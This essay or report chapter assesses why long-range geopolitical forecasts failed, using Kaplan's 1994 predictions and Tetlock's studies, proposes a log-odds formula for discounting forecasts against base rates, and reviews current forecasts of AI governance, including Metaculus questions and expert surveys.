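Many people blame the failures on liberal hopes. In *How Fear Killed Liberalism*, Walt (2025) nominated the belief that the world was heading inexorably towards a peaceful, liberal future as the worst geopolitical forecast of the past 50 years. There was also social pressure to be optimistic. Meadows (1994) began a newspaper column about Kaplan's essay by remarking that it was "unacceptable to be terminally pessimistic in public".

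If optimism caused the errors, pessimists should have done better, and Kaplan is a good test because he was as pessimistic as anyone. After visiting slums in West Africa and Turkey in 1993, he argued that scarce water, exhausted soil, disease and more jobless young men would weaken governments until borders meant little and war became hard to tell from crime. He thought West Africa showed where most of the world was "eventually" heading, a claim too vague to score. Turkey's slums impressed him because he found poverty there but little crime.

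According to the essay, its themes would explain "the next fifty years". The magazine's cover, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, advertised a preview of "the first decades of the twenty-first century". The table therefore shows whether undated forecasts had come true by the end of 2020. It counts statements with "could" or "may" as predictions, as it does for Waltz's forecasts.

| Kaplan's forecast | Due | What happened | Grade |
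|---|---|---|---|
| Order breaks down in Ivory Coast | 2020 | Coup in 1999, then civil war | Right |
| Nigeria's population doubles | 2019 | From about 90 million, as published, to about 200 million | Right |
| Ivory Coast has 39 million people | 2025 | About 33 million | Right direction but wrong timing |
| France withdraws from its former West African colonies | 2020 | Thousands of troops still in the region; most left by 2025 | Right direction but wrong timing |
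| Nigeria splits into several pieces | 2020 | Still one country | Wrong |
| Egypt and Ethiopia fight over the Nile | 2020 | No war | Wrong |
| A "wall of disease" cuts Africa off | 2020 | Travel grew, and deaths from AIDS and malaria fell | Wrong |
| Hard regimes in Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria (from Homer-Dixon) | 2020 | Elected governments in all three | Wrong |

Two of the eight forecasts were right, and one of those was about population. The best forecast was about Ivory Coast, which most Western observers still considered a success story in 1994. France did eventually leave, as Kaplan predicted, but partly for a different reason. He expected French officials to lose interest, but in Niger the officers who seized power in 2023 told French troops to leave.

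Kaplan graded himself more generously in *The Anarchy That Came* (The National Interest, 2018). He wrote that a journalist can't know what will happen next week or several decades from now, but can make readers less surprised by what happens in 5, 10 or 15 years. By that standard he did well. Rebels devastated Sierra Leone's capital in 1999, Liberia's war lasted until 2003 and Ivory Coast remained divided or unstable until 2011. But he chose the standard after the events, and it leaves out the later years in which Sierra Leone and Ivory Coast recovered. Its 15-year limit is also much shorter than the essay's 50-year horizon.

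Kaplan also changed his account of how scarcity leads to war. In 1994 he wrote that Egypt and Ethiopia might go to war over a shortage, but in a 2016 Carnegie Council interview, *Robert Kaplan on the Underlying Forces that Drive our "Post-Modern" World*, he said that nobody goes to war with a neighbour for that reason. In his later account, scarcity is an indirect influence that inflames existing divisions. This is more plausible but harder to test, since he wrote in 2018 that reports of a conflict would never mention the falling water table behind it.

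Kaplan's more serious admissions were that he had linked disorder in poor countries too closely to instability in the West, and that he may have been wrong to play down major wars between states. Russia's invasion of Ukraine four years later supported the second admission, which matters most here. Kaplan was very pessimistic, but he expected violence to come from the collapse of weak states and underestimated the danger from strong ones.

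A bias towards one's own theory can explain that error, whereas a bias towards optimism cannot. It also explains why Waltz expected Japan to seek great-power status and why Friedman and LeBard expected a war in the Pacific. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock described the same pattern among experts on the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Liberals feared that President Reagan was driving Moscow back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Neither side expected Gorbachev's reforms, yet nearly everyone felt vindicated by them.

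Knowing these forecasters' theories helps us guess which way their forecasts would fail, so the misses were not just bad luck. But these forecasters became famous partly for applying one idea boldly, so such errors are probably less common among forecasters in general. Optimism may better explain which forecasts governments adopted. Clinton used the hopeful forecast about China to win a vote in Congress, while no government planned for the predicted war with Japan.

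### People react to trends

Political trends usually have losers, and some of them have the power to resist. The peaceful revolutions that removed governments in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004 seemed to make further revolutions more likely, but they also showed other rulers what to look for. In 2006 Russia tightened its control over non-governmental organisations, especially those with foreign funding. The fall of the Soviet Communist Party encouraged Western forecasters, but China's leaders learned what to avoid from it, as their own party spent years studying its causes.

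Some people who had seen other regimes fall misjudged North Korea. Blaine Harden, a reporter who had covered failed states in Africa and the end of communism in Eastern Europe, wrote that the country looked "ripe—indeed, overripe" for the same kind of collapse. In the passage, which Far Outliers' *Political Implosion Journalism* reproduces, he says he had spent over a year looking for a story that would explain how repression held the country together. The Council predicted North Korea's transformation but paid too little attention to what the country's rulers would do to prevent it.

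Gloomy forecasts can also fail because governments respond to the danger. Governments created a global fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria in 2002, and the United States began its own large AIDS programme the next year. Cheap drugs, bed nets and better treatment followed, and disease did not isolate Africa as Kaplan had warned it might.

A forecast may have failed because it neglected a reaction or because of bad luck. To tell which, a reviewer can look for a countermeasure that someone took because of the trend and check whether the trend changed where the countermeasure applied. The evidence of a neglected reaction is good for AIDS, because deaths fell as treatment spread. It is weaker for China. The government clearly acted to prevent political change, but nobody can observe whether China would have liberalised otherwise.

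A forecaster can allow for this by splitting the question. Suppose someone in 1996 gave China a 65% chance of meeting Rowen's mark by 2015 if its leaders did nothing to stop it, a 10% chance if they resisted with skill, and even odds of each. The overall forecast would be

0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 38%.

Its Brier score would be 0.14, compared with 0.42 for "likely" on its own. These numbers are invented, but writing down the second case would at least have made the forecaster consider how the party might respond.

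### When a forecast changes what it predicts

Governments react to forecasts as well as to trends. According to *The Environmental Factor* in The Wilson Quarterly, Kaplan's essay electrified readers "all the way to the White House", and a senior State Department official had it sent to every US embassy. Within a year, according to *The Frighteners* in the London Review of Books, everyone in Britain and the United States who worked in the countries Kaplan described had a copy, and many found the essay's "irreversible hopelessness" hard to shake off.

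A warning like this might frighten governments into sending help and so prove false, or persuade them that help is useless and so come true. According to the journalist Elizabeth Drew, an earlier book of Kaplan's, *Balkan Ghosts*, had the second effect in 1993, when its picture of old ethnic hatreds made President Clinton doubt that the United States could do much in Bosnia. Kaplan objected that he had publicly supported intervention, but a book can lead readers to a policy its author does not support.

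People can easily credit forecasts with too much influence. Britain intervened in Sierra Leone in 2000 after rebels captured hundreds of UN peacekeepers and threatened the capital, and its troops helped turn the war. An admirer of Kaplan could say that his warning had prepared the way, but the rebels' actions would have alarmed the British government without it. Showing that a forecast changed an outcome would require records of officials citing it before they decided. Without such records, a forecaster can excuse any false alarm by saying that people listened to the warning.

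### How experts explain failed forecasts

Tetlock studied such excuses systematically in two articles, published in 1998 and 1999. He began with the past, asking specialists in history and world politics how strongly they believed in general theories, such as the realist claim that states unite against any power that threatens to dominate them. He then suggested ways history might have gone differently, for example that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if its air force had kept bombing British airfields and radar stations.

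The experts judged whether the first event in each what-if scenario could have happened, whether it would have led to the second, and whether the result would have changed history much. On all three points, those who believed a theory resisted the scenarios that threatened it. They rarely denied that the first event was possible, and most often said that history would have ended up in much the same place.

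This does not prove bias, since someone might believe a theory because such near misses seem implausible. So Tetlock also measured how much each expert disliked ambiguity. The experts rated eight statements, such as "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways", on a nine-point scale, and coders scored how far their written answers about the 20th century weighed opposing causes. Experts who preferred simple, settled answers resisted the near misses most.

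Tetlock then turned to real forecasts, which take up seven of the twelve studies in the 1999 article. Experts predicted events such as the fate of the Soviet Communist Party over the five years from 1988, and he interviewed them again once the outcome was known. Those who were 80% confident were right only about half the time. On yes-or-no questions, that gives an average Brier score of 0.34, which is worse than the score for always saying 50%.

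Most of those who had been wrong did not seriously change their minds. They had five main defences:

- The condition for the forecast was never met.
- The condition was met, but an outside shock intervened.
- The event almost happened.
- The event will still happen, and the forecast was just off on timing.
- Politics is too unpredictable for a failed forecast to count against a theory.

Experts who had expected a harsher Soviet regime pointed to the hardliners' coup of August 1991, which collapsed after three days. Those who had expected white minority rule to survive in South Africa said it would have survived without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. The more confident experts had been, the more of these defences they used. Experts who relied heavily on them kept most of their confidence in their original view, while those who did not use them lowered theirs.

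Tetlock warned against treating every defence of a failed forecast as an excuse, since any of them may be true. The best evidence of bias is a double standard. The experts who most disliked ambiguity were the readiest to say that a failed forecast had almost come true, and the most reluctant to admit that history had almost gone against their theory. If near misses count in a theory's favour, they must also count against it. Someone who says that the 1991 Soviet coup nearly proved them right, and that those who predicted reform were lucky, should accept that some of their own successes were lucky too.

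Under the grading rule, an unmet condition is a legitimate defence of a forecast only if the condition was checkable and the forecaster set it in advance. Mearsheimer can use this defence for his forecast of a more violent Europe, but not for his separate forecast that American troops would leave.

"Just off on timing" is legitimate if the forecaster also becomes less confident. Suppose a theory implies a 15% chance of some event each year, its rival implies 2%, and the two seem equally plausible at first. The theory gives about an 80% chance that the event happens within ten years. If ten years pass without it, the probability that the theory is right falls to

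0.85¹⁰/(0.85¹⁰ + 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 19%.

The event now has about a 30% chance of happening in the next ten years, down from 49% at the start. A forecaster who moves the date later but stays just as confident is ignoring the ten years in which the event didn't happen.

Some forecasters revise their views. De Waal (1997), in *Anarchy postponed*, welcomed signs that Kaplan was mellowing only three years after his 1994 essay, and compared him to Thomas Malthus, whose 1798 warning of famine is better remembered than his more sober later work. But Kaplan's revision was only partial. Novak (2026), in the Foreign Service Journal, describes him as still defending the essay.

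Imagining other outcomes in advance can help. In a 2001 study, Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to estimate the chance, on each day of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, that it would end violently. Experts who first considered how events might have gone differently thought war had remained possible for longer. But people give detailed stories too much weight, and the chances they assign to separate scenarios can add up to more than 100%, so anyone who uses this exercise should check the total.

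The table lists the direction in which each error pushed the forecasts and a way to correct it.

| Error | Sign of the bias | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting a rate past its conditions | Too much of whatever was already growing or shrinking | List what produced the rate, and adjust it if any of that is ending |
| Treating a correlation as a timetable | Change expected too soon | Use the yearly rate at which comparable countries made the change |
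| Right direction, wrong speed | China's growth too slow, political change usually too early | Give probabilities for several dates |
| Attachment to a theory | Towards whatever the theory predicts, hopeful or gloomy | Average with forecasts based on rival theories |
| Neglecting reaction | Towards the trend continuing | Ask who loses from the trend, and forecast with and without their resistance |
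| Ignoring the forecast's own effect | Too high if a warning prompts action, too low if it discourages action | Give separate probabilities for each policy response |
| Defending a failed forecast | Too much confidence in the old view | Write down conditions and dates beforehand, and lower confidence when they pass |

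## Turning a track record into a discount

A reader who knows why old forecasts failed still has to decide how far to adjust a new one. Suppose an author gives a treaty a 70% chance within 15 years, but comparable treaties have succeeded 10% of the time and the author's earlier forecasts were often wrong. The reader needs a rule for choosing a number between 10% and 70%.

### The formula

A plain average of the two percentages works badly near 0% and 100%, where small differences matter most. Going from 1% to 2% doubles a risk, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. Statisticians therefore often work with log-odds:

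logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.20 and 10% has −2.20. If p is the stated probability, b the base rate and w a weight between 0 and 1, the discounted probability p′ satisfies

logit(p′) = logit(b) + w[logit(p) − logit(b)].

The term in brackets is the difference between the forecast and the base rate, and w is the share of that difference the reader keeps. A weight of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a weight of 0 replaces it with the base rate.

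For the treaty, p is 70% and b is 10%. Their log-odds are 0.847 and −2.197, a gap of 3.045 before rounding. If w is 0.3,

logit(p′) = −2.197 + 0.3 × 3.045 ≈ −1.284,

which is a probability of about 22%. If w is 0.5, the result is about 34%. (Averaging the percentages directly with the same weights would give 28% and 40%.)

The discount can also raise a forecast. Of the border questions that Tetlock's forecasters answered in 1997, 23% ended in a change within 25 years. If someone had given one of those changes a 5% chance, a weight of 0.5 would have raised the forecast to about 11%.

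The formula fails for forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% because their log-odds are infinite. Tetlock and colleagues, who had the same problem with their logarithmic scores, changed 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%.

### Estimating the weight from old forecasts

If a forecaster has a record of stated probabilities and known outcomes, a logistic regression can estimate w. It finds the line that best predicts the outcomes from the forecasts:

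log-odds of the event = a + w × logit(p).

*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2023) uses this line to test calibration. If a is 0 and the slope w is 1, the probabilities need no adjustment. When a is near 0, the probabilities are too extreme if w is below 1 and too close to 50% if w is above 1.

Suppose a forecaster said 10% on 100 occasions and the event happened on 10 of them, and said 90% on another 100 occasions and the event happened on 50 of them. From the first group to the second, the log-odds of the forecasts rise by 4.39, but the log-odds of the outcomes rise by only 2.20, so w is 0.5.

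Real records rarely give so much detail, but a rough estimate is possible from a single point. In Tetlock's twenty-year study, events that experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. A typical question had three possible answers, so a base rate of one-third is reasonable, and

w = [logit(0.70) − logit(0.33)]/[logit(0.90) − logit(0.33)] ≈ 0.53.

The experts who made five-year forecasts in 1988 did worse. Those who were 80% confident were right about half the time, which gives a weight of 0.33 with the same base rate.

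We can apply the same calculation to the published theses of the 1990s. Of the forecasts graded so far, 20 predicted a change and came from individual authors (Rowen, Mearsheimer, Waltz, Layne, Friedman and LeBard, Van Evera, Fukuyama and Kaplan). Five were right. If each author meant "likely", or 65%, and such changes have a base rate of 10%, then w is 0.39. If the base rate is 20%, w is only 0.14.

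### Bias and noise

A forecaster's estimates can miss consistently in one direction, which is bias, or scatter unpredictably around the right answer, which is noise. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) recommends removing bias before combining forecasts, because averaging across people cancels much of their noise but none of the bias they share.

The forecaster with 200 forecasts had both problems. The forecasts averaged 50% but only 30% of the events happened, so they were too high overall. They were also too far apart. Adding a shift, s, to the formula separates the corrections:

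logit(p′) = logit(b) + w[logit(p) − logit(b)] + s.

Here b is 30%, w is 0.5 and s is −0.675.

| Stated | After the pull to the base rate | After the shift as well | How often the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% | 10% |

The 10% forecasts end where they began because the pull raises them and the shift lowers them by the same amount.

Noise calls for a pull because an unusually high forecast is more likely than an average one to contain an upward error. Suppose that the forecaster's moves away from the base rate, in log-odds, are the sum of real knowledge with variance V and random error with variance N. The best estimate then keeps approximately this share of each move:

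w = V/(V + N).

w is 0.5 if the error varies as much as the knowledge does, and 0.3 if the error varies two and a third times as much.

Shifting forecasts in one direction is only safe with evidence of bias on the same topic. Tetlock's forecasters overestimated nuclear proliferation and underestimated border changes, so a shift learned from either topic would have made forecasts on the other worse. The 1990s forecasts also erred towards whatever their authors' own theories predicted, so they had no common bias to correct. For a new subject, moving forecasts towards the base rate is the better default.

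### Why a calibrated forecaster needs no discount

A calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.21. Discounting them to 34% would worsen it to

(0.34 − 0.70)² + 0.70 × 0.30 ≈ 0.34.

This holds whether the events are one year or 50 years away. Distant events are harder to predict, but a calibrated forecaster has already allowed for that by staying closer to the base rate, so discounting the forecast further would count the same uncertainty twice.

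The 5- to 25-year forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored came close to this standard. Their calibration error was 0.002 to 0.003, and the square root of that gives a typical gap of about 5 percentage points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. But most of the forecasts were near zero, so the overall score barely reflects the generalists' 83 proliferation forecasts above 50%, nearly half of which were wrong. Readers should therefore discount a generalist's forecast of 70%, even though the generalists were well calibrated overall.

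Published theses deserve a heavier discount than scored, anonymous probabilities. Suppose that 100 analysts estimate the chance of a war between two allies, each with some random error. The analyst with the highest estimate is the most likely to write a book about it, and that estimate probably contains a large upward error. Authors also gain attention from bold claims, while anonymous forecasters gain nothing from overstating theirs. However, Open Philanthropy suggests that anonymous forecasters may try less hard because nobody will know how they did.

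In the rough estimates above, published forecasts also get less weight (0.14 to 0.39) than scored ones (0.33 and 0.53). The ranges overlap, and nobody has tested the difference by asking the same people for both kinds of forecast.

The discount formula corrects overconfidence while keeping a forecast of 72% above one of 70%. Rounding can erase such differences, and it made forecasts less accurate in the data of Friedman and colleagues.

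### Does accuracy fall with distance?

The discount should be larger for longer-range forecasts only if their calibration is worse, and in Tetlock's twenty-year study it was barely worse. According to figures that Open Philanthropy reproduces, specialists' calibration error was 0.023 for forecasts of one or two years and 0.026 for longer ones, mostly of three to five years. Generalists' error fell from 0.024 to 0.020. The typical gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened therefore stayed at 14 to 16 percentage points.

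Open Philanthropy also cites results from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were no better than chance at predicting whether an event would happen. The project's best forecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) is the largest collection of forecasts that look decades ahead. It covers 423 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and resources, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. (The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015* contributed only one forecast, which failed.) Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted date, and found no significant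 difference in success rate between shorter-range and longer-range forecasts.

That rule is more lenient towards distant forecasts, since a 10-year forecast could miss by three years and a 30-year forecast by nine. The last column shows Mullins's calculations of how often a random guess at the date would succeed under the same rule.

| Length of forecast | Successes | Success rate | Random guess |
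|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 124 | 34% | 13–22% |
| Over 20 years | 94 of 252 | 37% | 23–38% |

The 10-year forecasts succeeded almost three times as often as random guesses would have, while the longest-range ones may have done little or no better than guessing. So forecasters' skill probably declined with range, even though their success rate held steady.

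Muehlhauser commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy and chose its documents, but advises against drawing major conclusions from it. He is not convinced by the comparison with random guessing, which also weakens the reading of the table above. He objects that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but Mullins marked the forecast as a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. Researchers could also verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess, and those may have been the easier ones to check.

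A forecast's subject affected its accuracy more than its time horizon did. Mullins found that 41% of population forecasts succeeded but only 18% of economic ones. Albright (2002) found that about 80% of 1967 technology forecasts for the year 2000 were right in computers and communication, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to the steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing already had. A weight estimated from one subject may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

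### Adjusting a forecast date

When a forecast gives a date instead of a probability, a reader can correct for bias by moving the median date and for overconfidence by widening the range around it. Multiplying or dividing the waiting times works better than adding or subtracting years, because subtraction can put the start of the range in the past.

Suppose a forecaster expects an event in 10 years, with an 80% chance that it takes between 5 and 20. Past events took 1.5 times as long as this forecaster expected, and even after that correction only half of them fell inside the 80% ranges. The median moves to 15 years. On a bell curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side of the middle and a 50% range extends 0.67, so the true spread is about 1.9 times the stated one. The original range ran from half the median to twice the median. The new one runs from

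15/2^1.9 ≈ 4 years to 15 × 2^1.9 ≈ 56 years.

These dates assume that the event eventually happens. If there is a 20% chance that it never does, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having happened moves from 15 years to about 21.

Estimating the shift is hard because an event that has not happened has no date error. Mullins could calculate errors for only 19 of the 58 forecasts that relied on expert opinion, because the other 39 events had not happened by 2018. The 19 events came about six years earlier than predicted on average, so experts seem too cautious if the missing events are left out. Nearly all 58 forecasts came from a 1964 study and were due by 2000, which makes those missing events at least 18 years late. Counting each of them as 18 years late changes the average to about ten years late.

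Wide ranges can be accurate over very long periods. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2021) used past data to test statistical forecasts up to 50 years ahead. For economic growth, inflation and labour productivity, several models gave 68% ranges that contained the actual outcome roughly 68% of the time in the median country, so a reader has no reason to widen ranges like these.

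### How small the sample is

The estimates of w for the 1990s theses rest on five successes in 20 forecasts. Even if the 20 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 9% to 49%. With a base rate of 10%, w could then be anywhere from 0 to about 0.77.

The forecasts were not independent, because they all describe the same few decades and several share a subject, such as Rowen's four on China. If n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

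n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.2 (an invented but modest figure), that is about four.

Much larger datasets have the same problem. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyzes 353 million trades on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. Many trades concern the same event, and accounting for this made the margins of error about 50 times as wide. Margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, so 2,500 trades carried about as much information as one independent observation.

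Guthrie and Franck show that a track record can leave a wide range of slopes plausible even when the events are independent. They stretched a season of ice hockey forecasts from a range of 26–78% to 10–91%, and their test still gave a 95% probability that the forecasts were calibrated. The 1990s record is enough to judge that bold theses need a heavy discount, but not to tell whether their weight should be 0.2 or 0.4.

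### When an average should become more extreme

An average of forecasts can be too cautious. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts start at 50%, each sees a test flip land heads, and each raises their forecast of heads on the next flip to two-thirds. If they saw the same flip, two-thirds is the right combined forecast. If they saw different flips, two heads have come up and the right forecast is three-quarters, but their average is still two-thirds.

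Random error can also make an average of forecasts too cautious. As *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains, probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so errors near either end tend to push the average towards 50%.

The discount formula can correct this with a weight above 1, which moves a forecast away from the base rate. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) stresses that the starting point should be the base rate, not 50%. In a region where it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% means rain is more likely than usual. A weight of 1.5 raises the forecast to 36%. Pushing it away from 50% by the same factor would lower it to 22%, barely above the base rate.

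Political prediction markets seem to need this kind of correction. Le found a slope of 1.73 for political prices on the Kalshi exchange more than a month before the outcome. Based on the slope alone, a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 81%.

These markets mostly cover events months ahead, and the case for sharpening is weaker over decades. In Tetlock's 25-year forecasts, a simple average did slightly better than a method that assumed each forecaster had separate information. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also warns that researchers must choose how much to sharpen, so a factor that fits old data well may do worse on new questions. It is safer not to sharpen an average of long-range forecasts unless the forecasters clearly relied on different evidence.

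### The choice of base rate

The table shows what happens to a 70% forecast under different base rates and weights.

| Base rate | w = 0.2 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 26% | 52% |
| 10% | 17% | 22% | 34% | 56% |
| 20% | 28% | 33% | 43% | 60% |
| 40% | 46% | 49% | 56% | 64% |

When w is below 0.5, the base rate counts more than the forecast. With w at 0.3, raising the base rate from 5% to 40% increases the result from 14% to 49%. With a base rate of 10%, raising w from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the result only from 17% to 34%.

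The base rate depends on which cases the reader counts. Two of the 21 candidates on Tetlock's 1997 proliferation list, or about 10%, became declared nuclear powers within 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues point out that including every country would have made the rate much smaller, since nobody expects countries like Iceland or Fiji to build a bomb. Two out of roughly 190 countries is about 1%. With a weight of 0.3 on the forecast, a 70% forecast becomes 22% if the base rate is 10%, and 5% if it is 1%.

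The narrow group is better here because its members had nuclear programmes or the means to start one. But a group can be too narrow. If it includes only countries that seemed close to a bomb, its base rate already reflects much of what the forecaster knew, and combining that rate with the forecast counts the same evidence twice.

A weight should also be used only with the base rate from which it was estimated. For the 20 published theses, a base rate of 10% gave a weight of 0.39, and a base rate of 20% gave a weight of 0.14. Either pair lowers a 70% forecast to 26% or 27%, but combining the 20% base rate with the 0.39 weight would give 37%.

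An old record can't supply the base rate for a new subject, and a reader may have several defensible comparison groups to choose from. If base rates from 5% to 20% and weights from 0.2 to 0.5 seem reasonable, a 70% forecast becomes anything from 10% to 43%. It is better to report that range than 22% alone, because the range shows how much depends on the choice of comparison.

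## Current long-range forecasts of AI governance

Some current forecasts of AI governance give a clear event, a date and a probability, so a reader can decide how much to discount them. People also cite expert surveys, scenarios and policy plans as forecasts, but most of these lack at least one of those three elements.

A forecast of how AI governance will turn out usually combines three claims: what AI will be able to do by some date, how governments and companies will respond, and what the response will achieve. Suppose someone gives very capable AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035, a treaty a 40% chance if it does, and the treaty a 50% chance of working. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12%. (These numbers are invented. None of the forecasts below gives a number for all three links.)

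### An agreement between the United States and China

Users of Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public questions and earn scores for accuracy, have been estimating the chance that the US and China will both join an AI treaty since March 2024. The question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In July 2025 users put the chance at 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040, close to their October 2024 estimates of 20%, 30% and 37%.

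The July figures imply a chance of about 4.6% a year until 2030 and about 3% a year after that. A falling rate makes sense if the users doubt that the two governments will ever be willing.

Metaculus users gave much higher probabilities on a nearly identical question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*. In December 2024, they gave 35% by 2030, 58% by 2035 and 70% by 2040. The main difference is that this question requires the treaty to be "signed by" both countries, while the other requires both to be "party to" it. Signing is easier, as the American record on the test-ban treaty shows. If the wording explained the whole gap, users would have to think that a treaty signed by 2035 had only about an even chance (30/58 ≈ 52%) of binding both countries by then. That isn't absurd, but some of the gap probably arose because different people answered each question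 or read it loosely. "The Metaculus forecast" for 2035 could therefore mean either 30% or 58%.

A treaty that only provided for monitoring AI would meet the criteria of both questions. The users are more doubtful about actual limits. In June 2026, Metaculus showed a 9% chance that the two countries would agree before 2029 to limit the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems).

Foreign-policy experts expect little global cooperation on AI governance. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected between April and June 2026. Respondents predicted the state of AI governance in 2035 on a scale from 0 (each major country runs its own competing framework) to 100 (all major countries follow common, enforced rules). A strong international AI agency would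 require something close to 100. More than 80% chose a score below 50, and the median was 29.

The forecast's accuracy cannot be checked, because a score of 29 is not a 29% probability and nobody in 2035 will be able to measure whether governance deserves a 29 or a 45. The sample was also narrow. The council recruited respondents from its own members and a network of partner institutes, 84% of respondents lived in North America, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Only 39% rated their knowledge of AI's technical development at 4 or 5 out of 5.

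Even so, the respondents' views are closer to the Metaculus forecasts than they look. More of them chose a US–Chinese deal than any other route to a binding agreement among many countries, so optimists and pessimists about global AI rules largely disagree about whether the US and China will reach a deal.

### Restrictions by national governments

Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). It surveyed them for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028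 and 75% by 2034.

These three dates imply a fairly steady chance of about 16% to 18% a year after 2028. The forecast is less bold than one about a single government, because any one of three governments could make it come true. If the three were equally likely to act and decided independently, each would need only about a 21% chance of acting by 2030 to give a combined chance of about 51% (1 − 0.79³).

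Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. The order doesn't count toward the forecast, because the question concerns a model's first release and Anthropic had already released both. But someone who remembers the forecast as "governments will step in" would say it came true almost at once.

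Forecasters who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld an earlier Mythos model, which suggested to them that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also cited Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission can tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Those powers were due to take effect in August 2026. Forecasters who expected a later date replied that governments have less reason to act when companies hold back voluntarily, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it. Their argument draws on habits that governments formed with slower-moving technologies, and the June order is at least a partial exception to those habits.

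In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a 23% chance that the US government would take control of an AI company or project before 2029, and about a 40% chance of US restrictions on computing capacity before 2050. The second forecast works out to about 2% a year, about an eighth of the institute's rate for a restricted release. Limiting computing power is more drastic than delaying one product, but a gap this large also suggests that the two groups of forecasters disagree about how readily governments will act.

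A serious accident might change governments' minds. The institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if so, even odds that it would happen by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by 2035. More than 70% of Brandt and Segal's respondents thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. Multiplying the two figures would not give the chance of that outcome, because the second is a share of respondents, all of whom might expect only a slight improvement.

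### Democracy and the concentration of power

The institute also asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, already are. The median expert expected little change overall, but gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian if AI progress was rapid, and a 5% chance that at least three would. "Rapid" here means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

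If the eight countries were independent and equally at risk, a 12% chance for each would give about a 25% chance of two or more failures and 6% of three or more, so the experts' two answers are consistent. But independence is doubtful, because a technology that helps one government watch and censor its citizens is available to the others. That should make several failures at once more likely than 5%.

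The forecast also depends on which index is used to classify countries. The institute uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which still counts India as a democracy, while V-Dem already classes it as an autocracy. The forecast also links AI capabilities directly to outcomes for democracy, leaving out any laws or court rulings the experts expected along the way. Those who forecast more authoritarian states argued that AI would make surveillance and repression easier. This argument relies on a single mechanism, much like Rowen's expectation that markets would loosen the party's control of information in China.

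Experts are split on who will control AI. In Brandt and Segal's survey, 46% expected two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and 54% expected dozens. Only 10% of the answers were near the middle of the scale, so an average would describe a world that few respondents expect. Of respondents aged 65 or over, 32% expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Among all respondents, 43% thought that a binding treaty would concentrate AI in fewer hands, perhaps because arms control agreements have tended to protect the states that already have the weapons.

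For *Welcome to 2036*, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists in late 2025, and 63% thought the world would be worse off in ten years. Yet 56% thought AI's impact would be positive, and 58% expected artificial general intelligence by then, according to IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036*. These percentages measure how many respondents held each view, not how likely they thought each outcome was.

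### Two opposite views of the next decade

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a story. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it. The team extrapolated trends in computing and AI ability, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. In the story, AI learns to do AI research, improves itself very quickly and becomes far more capable than any human.

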